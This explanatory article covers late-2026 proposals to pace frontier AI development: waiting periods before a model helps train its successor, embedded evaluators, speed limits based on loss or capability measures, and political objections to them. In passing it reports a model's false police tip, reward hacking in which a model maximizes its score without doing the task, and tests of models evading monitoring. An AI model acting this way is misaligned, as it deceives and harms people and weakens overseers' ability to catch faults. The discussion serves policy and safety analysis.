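In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to slow capability improvements so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

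One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow the growth and give developers time to find faults before a model influences its successor. Suppose each generation takes four months and doubles the deviation. If all progress stopped during a three-month wait, the doubling time would rise to seven months, and a year's delay in correction would multiply the deviation by 3.3 instead of 8. In practice, people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the benefit would be smaller. The wait also has to be long enough for developers to find faults. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false police tip, which is longer than a 60-day wait but shorter than a 90-day one. For now, the company plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

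Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, so they could notice a problem during development that an outside tester would see only at release. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei. Detecting problems earlier shortens the feedback loop, but if the evaluators can only report a problem, the total delay still depends on how quickly somebody with the authority to stop the work acts on the report.

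Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. A single delay postpones capability growth without slowing its rate. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. If a deviation doubles every four months, it grows by less than 2 per cent in three days, compared with 27 per cent in six weeks.

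Competition limits what one company can achieve by delaying. If a rival is two weeks behind the leader, a six-week delay by the leader postpones the frontier by at most two weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continues during the delay. But the forecast covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and a company that spends the six weeks on security may still be better prepared for them.

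### What a speed limit should measure

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specified milestone. Slow progress on these safeguards would then delay capabilities too, whereas a fixed wait would end on schedule even if the safeguards hadn't improved.

Such a limit needs a good sensor, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, doubts that loss is one. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index of capability that Anthropic uses internally:

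| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score without doing the task as intended. He would combine capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor.

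### Who would set the pace

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The objection is about who would benefit, and it could be right even if the waits worked as intended. A company that helps choose the measure behind a speed limit can favour one that suits its own models. Independent evaluators and a public definition of each limit would reduce that problem, but large companies would still have a cost advantage in complying with any rule.

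thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects from the other side that Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, and that by racing to lead the field it draws others into the race.

Governments were unenthusiastic about the September call. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported it, but that Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Without agreement between the two countries, a speed limit on American companies would slow frontier AI development only until a company not bound by it caught up.
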